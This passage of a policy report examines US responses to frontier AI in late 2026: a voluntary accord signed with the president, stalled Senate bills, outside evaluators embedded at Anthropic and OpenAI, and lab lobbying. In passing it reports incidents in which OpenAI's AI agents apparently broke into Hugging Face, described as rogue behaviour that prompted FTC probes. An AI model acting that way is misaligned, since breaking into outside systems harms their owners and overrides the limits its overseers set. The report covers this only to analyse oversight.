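The board committee may be the most useful layer. Directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them. The reports would also leave a record that a plaintiff or a committee with subpoena power could demand after an accident.

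A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the deal "morally binding". Breaking it might still have legal consequences, because the FTC can treat a company's false public promise as deceptive. The agency would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". A failure to appoint an auditor would be easier to prove, but even that might be difficult because the quoted text gives no deadline.

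Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is a reason to hire good inspectors, and the government already had some in its own AI centre. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, whose investigation became public the next day.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, because the signatories conceded only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in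 many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### The bill that one senator blocked

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

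The attempt therefore shows very little about how the Senate would have voted. Senators often request unanimous consent for a bill they expect someone to block, to put the objection on the record. Warner, a Democrat and the vice chair of the intelligence committee, said he would keep pushing.

A statute would have differed from the accord in several ways, whatever safety measures each contained:

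| | The accord | A law such as Warner's |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Every company the law covers, willing or not |
| Who can change the terms | The companies | Congress |
| Who decides what the words mean | Each company | Courts, and any agency Congress puts in charge |
| What happens on breach | Bad publicity, and perhaps a claim of deception | Whatever penalty Congress sets |
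| What it took to adopt | Seven signatures | Both chambers and the president |

The last row helps explain why the accord came first. Trump opposed new AI legislation, and a president can veto a bill. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had made the House's own earlier AI proposals "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Johnson was also one of the people who could have given the House Democrats their hearing.

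A company could sign the accord and still support a bill, and OpenAI was already backing the FRONTIER Act. But senators who wanted a reason to wait could now cite the accord, which the president had signed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI soon went further than the accord's third layer. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other groups that study or test AI models.

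| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently |
| What the lab can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

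In METR's case, Anthropic's terms look better, since a person with an employee's access can follow a problem wherever it leads, while an agreed scope may exclude it. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI brought in more groups, so another evaluator is more likely to catch what a friendly or overworked one misses.

The right to publish is an advance on the accord, under which a damning audit could stop at the board. Its value depends on the redactions. OpenAI can remove what is confidential, and Hawley had already objected to how much it removed from its own report in August. A lab has good reasons to hide details that would help hackers or rivals, but readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a security flaw or an embarrassing email.

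Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the day-to-day work, but a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't remove her, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to let it in. METR also now works inside both labs and could lose a great deal of access if it fell out with either.

Unlike an ordinary auditor of controls, evaluators with broad access could perhaps learn what managers knew about a past incident. But they can't put managers under oath or punish them for deleting messages. A committee could ask the evaluators to testify about what they saw, though the labs' confidentiality terms might be a problem.

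### Anthropic's draft law

The day after Anthropic announced its METR arrangement, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They had three main complaints:

- Evaluators wouldn't need a licence.
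- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The bill included a federal override of some state laws.

If evaluators don't need a license, a lab could hire one with little skill or little willingness to challenge it. But a slow or hostile licensing office could shut out the small non-profits that do much of the best testing.

The standard of proof is a bigger problem. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, it admitted that its tests often couldn't determine how dangerous a model was. If Anthropic often couldn't do this with full access to its own models, government lawyers would rarely be able to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

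A high standard has some merit, though, because a government that can easily block a model can also do it to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since Amodei is, by Basu's description, a bogeyman for Trump's supporters.

Anthropic conceded the third complaint, saying that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. States had been passing AI laws while Congress had not, so a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones could leave the public with less protection than before. Anthropic made this concession only after the draft leaked and people outside Congress could read it.

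### A commission, and the bills left waiting

On 23 October, Baird proposed a congressional commission on AI that would make its first report within six months. If Congress had created it that day, the report would have been due in late April 2027, in time for a new Congress to use. The commission's members would include the leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, public interest groups, independent experts, and AI developers.

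Baird cites as precedents the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second is a good model for finding out what went wrong because Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas, but Baird's proposal doesn't mention them. She also praises a private task force, run by the foundation she then headed, that in its first six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. The official commission took 20 months to absorb and build on that plan.

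A commission of this kind would probably write better rules than a committee working alone, but it would be less suited to finding out what happened at OpenAI. This is because developers would sit on a body considering their own responsibilities, and six months is a short time to win a dispute over documents.

A narrower, bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta described would create a standing board to review AI and cybersecurity failures, so that an inquiry would no longer depend on a senator taking an interest.

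In early December, the AI measure closest to passing dealt with chip exports. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that Congress was considering tighter limits on chip sales as part of its annual defence bill. Those limits would affect who could buy the hardware but wouldn't require any lab to disclose its records. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

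## Do the AI labs' commitments fit the pattern?

By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of these AI safety bills, so at the national level the labs were still working mainly under their own promises. The table scores the White House commitments of 2023, the accord of September 2026, and the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators that autumn.

| Test | White House commitments | September 2026 accord | Embedded evaluators |
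|---|---|---|---|
| Began before the threat | Partly: some labs already used outside testers | No: Hawley was already investigating OpenAI | Partly: METR had tested models for years, but the new access followed the break-ins |
| Addressed the complaint | Partly: they covered testing and security, but vaguely | Partly: it covers future break-ins, not what went wrong in the summer | Mostly: evaluators can check whether safeguards work |
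| Outsiders can see what an inquiry would compel | No: companies chose what to publish | No: auditors report to the board | Partly: METR sees much of what Anthropic's staff see, but can't put anyone under oath |
| Costly and hard to reverse | No: many items were cheap | No: a company can pick a mild auditor or walk away | Partly: a bad report would hurt, but a lab can end the access |
| Independent enforcer | No | No, though the FTC can act against false promises | No: evaluators can publish but can't order changes |
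| Support for a binding version | Varies by company | Varies by company | Mostly: OpenAI backs a bill that requires evaluators, and Anthropic has drafted its own |
| Survived | Partly: companies could show 53% of the items by the end of 2024 | Too early | Too early |

The evaluators do best, mainly because a lab with something to hide would be reluctant to let outsiders investigate and publish their findings. The accord scores hardly better than the cigarette companies' 1954 research promise. That score reflects the accord's terms, and the people who signed it may be sincere.

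The 2023 commitments are a poor example of heading off an inquiry, since the White House wanted a law to follow them and nobody seems to have claimed that they made an investigation unnecessary. The accord is a better example of heading off a law. Duball reports that Trump praised the labs' "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the signing, but there is no sign that anyone used the accord to ask Hawley to stop.

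It is harder to tell whether giving evaluators access fits the pattern. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, the same day the public learned of the FTC's demands for documents. The company may have known about the demands earlier, but Amodei had proposed this kind of access in September, and the arrangement probably took more than a few days to negotiate.

### Differences between the companies

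The companies behaved differently, which a single score for each commitment doesn't show. OpenAI and Anthropic could show they had met at least 80% of the 2023 items, while Apple could show only 13%. All six companies that signed the accord promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced access comparable to what Anthropic and OpenAI have given.

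Mistral's commitments are the least credible. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and two years later it hadn't. In November 2026 it signed another pledge, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised to build shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the pledge was too weak.

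By 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also signed ten principles named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted an earlier meeting (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore signed three pledges in less than ten weeks. A company gives up very little by signing, so we learn hardly anything from the third pledge that we hadn't learned from the first.

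### The case that they fit

Critics can point to the timing of the accord. On September 10, the day Hawley opened his investigation, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. On September 22, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies signed the accord a week later, two days before OpenAI's answers to Hawley were due.

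But there were so many threats that month that almost any date would have fallen just after one of them. The timing is good evidence that the companies were responding to political pressure, which hardly anyone disputes, but it does little to show which threat they had in mind.

The lack of an enforcer is a better argument. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Both objections would hold even if every company that signed meant to keep its word.

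Experts, analysts and former government evaluators also told the Associated Press that the labs appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the labs are more comfortable talking about human extinction than about hacking incidents, surveillance or the use of AI in war. Her complaint applies more to the labs' essays and speeches than to the accord, which covers hacking.

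OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that a lab wanted to trade voluntary measures for lighter rules. In March 2025, it suggested in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan a voluntary partnership between the companies and the federal government that would include relief from state AI laws. That August, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had by then had a safety agreement with CAISI, a federal agency, for a year.

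### The case that they don't

In the older cases, officials usually threatened to act and companies resisted. But in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for more government oversight, and Trump led the opposition, dismissing efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI argued that if the government wouldn't regulate, the labs needed independent auditors.

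Some of the measures also came well before the break-ins. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and both labs agreed to government testing in 2024. Hassabis proposed his standards body in July 2026, before any member of Congress had written to a lab about the incidents.

This case is stronger against the charge that the labs are avoiding rules than against the charge that they are avoiding questions. When the FTC demanded records, OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). That is the right answer, but Thorburn also promised to cooperate fully with a royal commission that he was trying to prevent.

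Some defenders of the accord don't rely on the labs' good intentions. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step and the start of a standard for self-regulation in frontier AI. Anyone who thinks Congress would write a bad law today has a reason to prefer such a standard. Companies can revise it in weeks as they learn how to audit these systems, and legislators can later adopt the parts that worked. INPO's history gives this view some support, although INPO operated alongside a regulator from the start.

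### Who preempted whom?

A company that wants to head off a law normally has to persuade a government that might pass one, but Trump didn't need persuading. He and the companies may have headed off Congress together. He could show voters a signed agreement five weeks before the midterm elections, and the companies got terms they could accept. Australia's government did something similar in 2016, when it strengthened ASIC as an alternative to a royal commission.

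The example of the polluting factory suggests that the labs needed to offer little. In that example, a law would bring the neighbours 10 units of clean-up, and a campaign would cost them 3. If a hostile president cuts the campaign's chance of success to 30%, the neighbours' expected gain is also 3, so the factory can prevent a campaign without offering anything. This reasoning roughly predicts a weak accord.

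The pattern doesn't explain the evaluators nearly as well, because the accord would have let Anthropic and OpenAI choose a much less intrusive auditor. The companies may have been thinking of state laws, a future president, or investors, or they may simply have wanted someone to check their work.

The White House also doesn't speak for every official. If the labs hoped the accord would keep federal investigators away, it failed within a month. About two weeks after the signing, the public learned that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

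### What the labs did when real bills came up

The labs' calls for regulation are the best evidence in their favour, and they can be checked against particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, and could have made them liable if they didn't. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

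In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for weaker enforcement, got much of what it wanted, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| SB 53 | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked California to accept federal or European agreements instead | Called it a positive step after it became law |
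| RAISE Act | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Co-founded an industry alliance that lobbied against it |
| Federal override | Opposed the moratorium, but put a partial override in its 2026 draft bill | Asked for relief from state laws | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |

Google also opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules to override state ones. Musk's support for the bill surprised many people because it would have applied to xAI.

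The labs became more supportive of the bills as the bills moved closer to what the labs were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so the law required little change. It still did some good, because a lab can no longer quietly drop its framework. But a company that endorses such a law shows much less willingness to be regulated than one that endorses a law requiring it to change.

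Anthropic's record is the best of the three. It endorsed SB 53 while its competitors hedged, and it opposed the moratorium when several of them wanted it. But its own draft bill includes an override, which fits badly with that record.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026 (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). In the third quarter of 2026 they spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives figures for individual companies:

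| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Much the same |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Much the same |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta outspent them all later in the year, with $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

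These totals show how much a company wanted to influence Washington, but not in which direction. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that has promoted a candidate who favours government oversight of AI, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

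Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. If that total includes all of Anthropic's money, a little over a fifth came from Anthropic, the one lab that was paying to promote more regulation. The centre, which campaigns for limits on election spending, compares the AI industry's spending to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against strict oversight.

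The two sides fought each other in a New York congressional primary. One candidate was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Earle reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic made a $10 million effort to help him, while Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him. Bores lost. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund Leading the Future, so OpenAI was welcoming the RAISE Act while one of its leaders was paying for a campaign against the act's sponsor. Brockman gave the money personally, so it is weaker evidence about the company, but he also signed the accord on OpenAI's behalf.

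### Do the labs want rules that suit them?

Anthropic's $40 million may have a selfish explanation too, if the labs want rules that are harder on their competitors than on themselves. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the big labs are building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026)).

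The laws they have supported don't fit this very well. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the burden falls on Anthropic and its biggest rivals, and start-ups escape most of it. A licensing scheme would protect large labs from competition much better, since a small company might never get a licence. Altman suggested one to the Senate in May 2023, but neither California nor New York adopted it.

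Rolfes's argument doesn't depend on a law, though, because a voluntary accord could give the big labs a reputation for safety just as well as a statute could. He thinks that reputation makes them look like the best choice for investors and chipmakers, whose money and computing power smaller labs also need.

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts what it might look like in their field. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals too heavily over others. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence they mentioned most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and it is close to Shoker's complaint about extinction and hacking. Interviews like these record what informed people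 suspect but can't measure how much influence the industry had.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits the experts' worry better than it fits the moat theory. It would have bound Anthropic as well as its competitors, but safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. A lab can sincerely want a law and also want to write it. Wanting to write the law may do more harm than openly opposing it, because legislators are more likely to trust a company that says it wants to be regulated.

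### Where AI differs from the older industries

The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one important respect, because cigarette companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI labs say publicly that theirs might be catastrophic. But no one can learn from a general warning about future models what OpenAI's managers knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

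The labs' employees are also unusually outspoken. In July 2026, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Outsiders waited four decades to read the cigarette companies' memos, while reporters had OpenAI's emails within about three months of the break-in. The public therefore loses less by not having an inquiry when staff are willing to talk, although leakers choose what to disclose.

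The speed of AI development makes delay more dangerous. A cigarette from 1964 was much like one from 1954, but labs replace their models within months, so an inquiry that starts a year late may examine a system nobody uses any more. Speed also strengthens the case for voluntary standards, since a detailed law can go out of date just as quickly.

The worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened, so researchers can't count them as they counted chemical releases. As with nuclear power, a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, which makes it more important for outsiders to see how the labs work.

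AI labs also compete much more fiercely than the nuclear companies did. Most nuclear companies had a local monopoly, so one that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a competitor. A lab that stops to fix a problem may lose its lead. This competition makes an AI version of INPO harder to sustain without a law, but also makes the labs' requests for binding rules more believable, because a rule that slows every lab solves a problem that a careful lab can't solve alone.

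Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public, which the big banks and cigarette companies had done long before their inquiries. Rolfes sees the planned share sales as a motive for looking cautious. They are also a reason to be accurate, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus. The FTC's demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares, when an open investigation could do the company the most harm.
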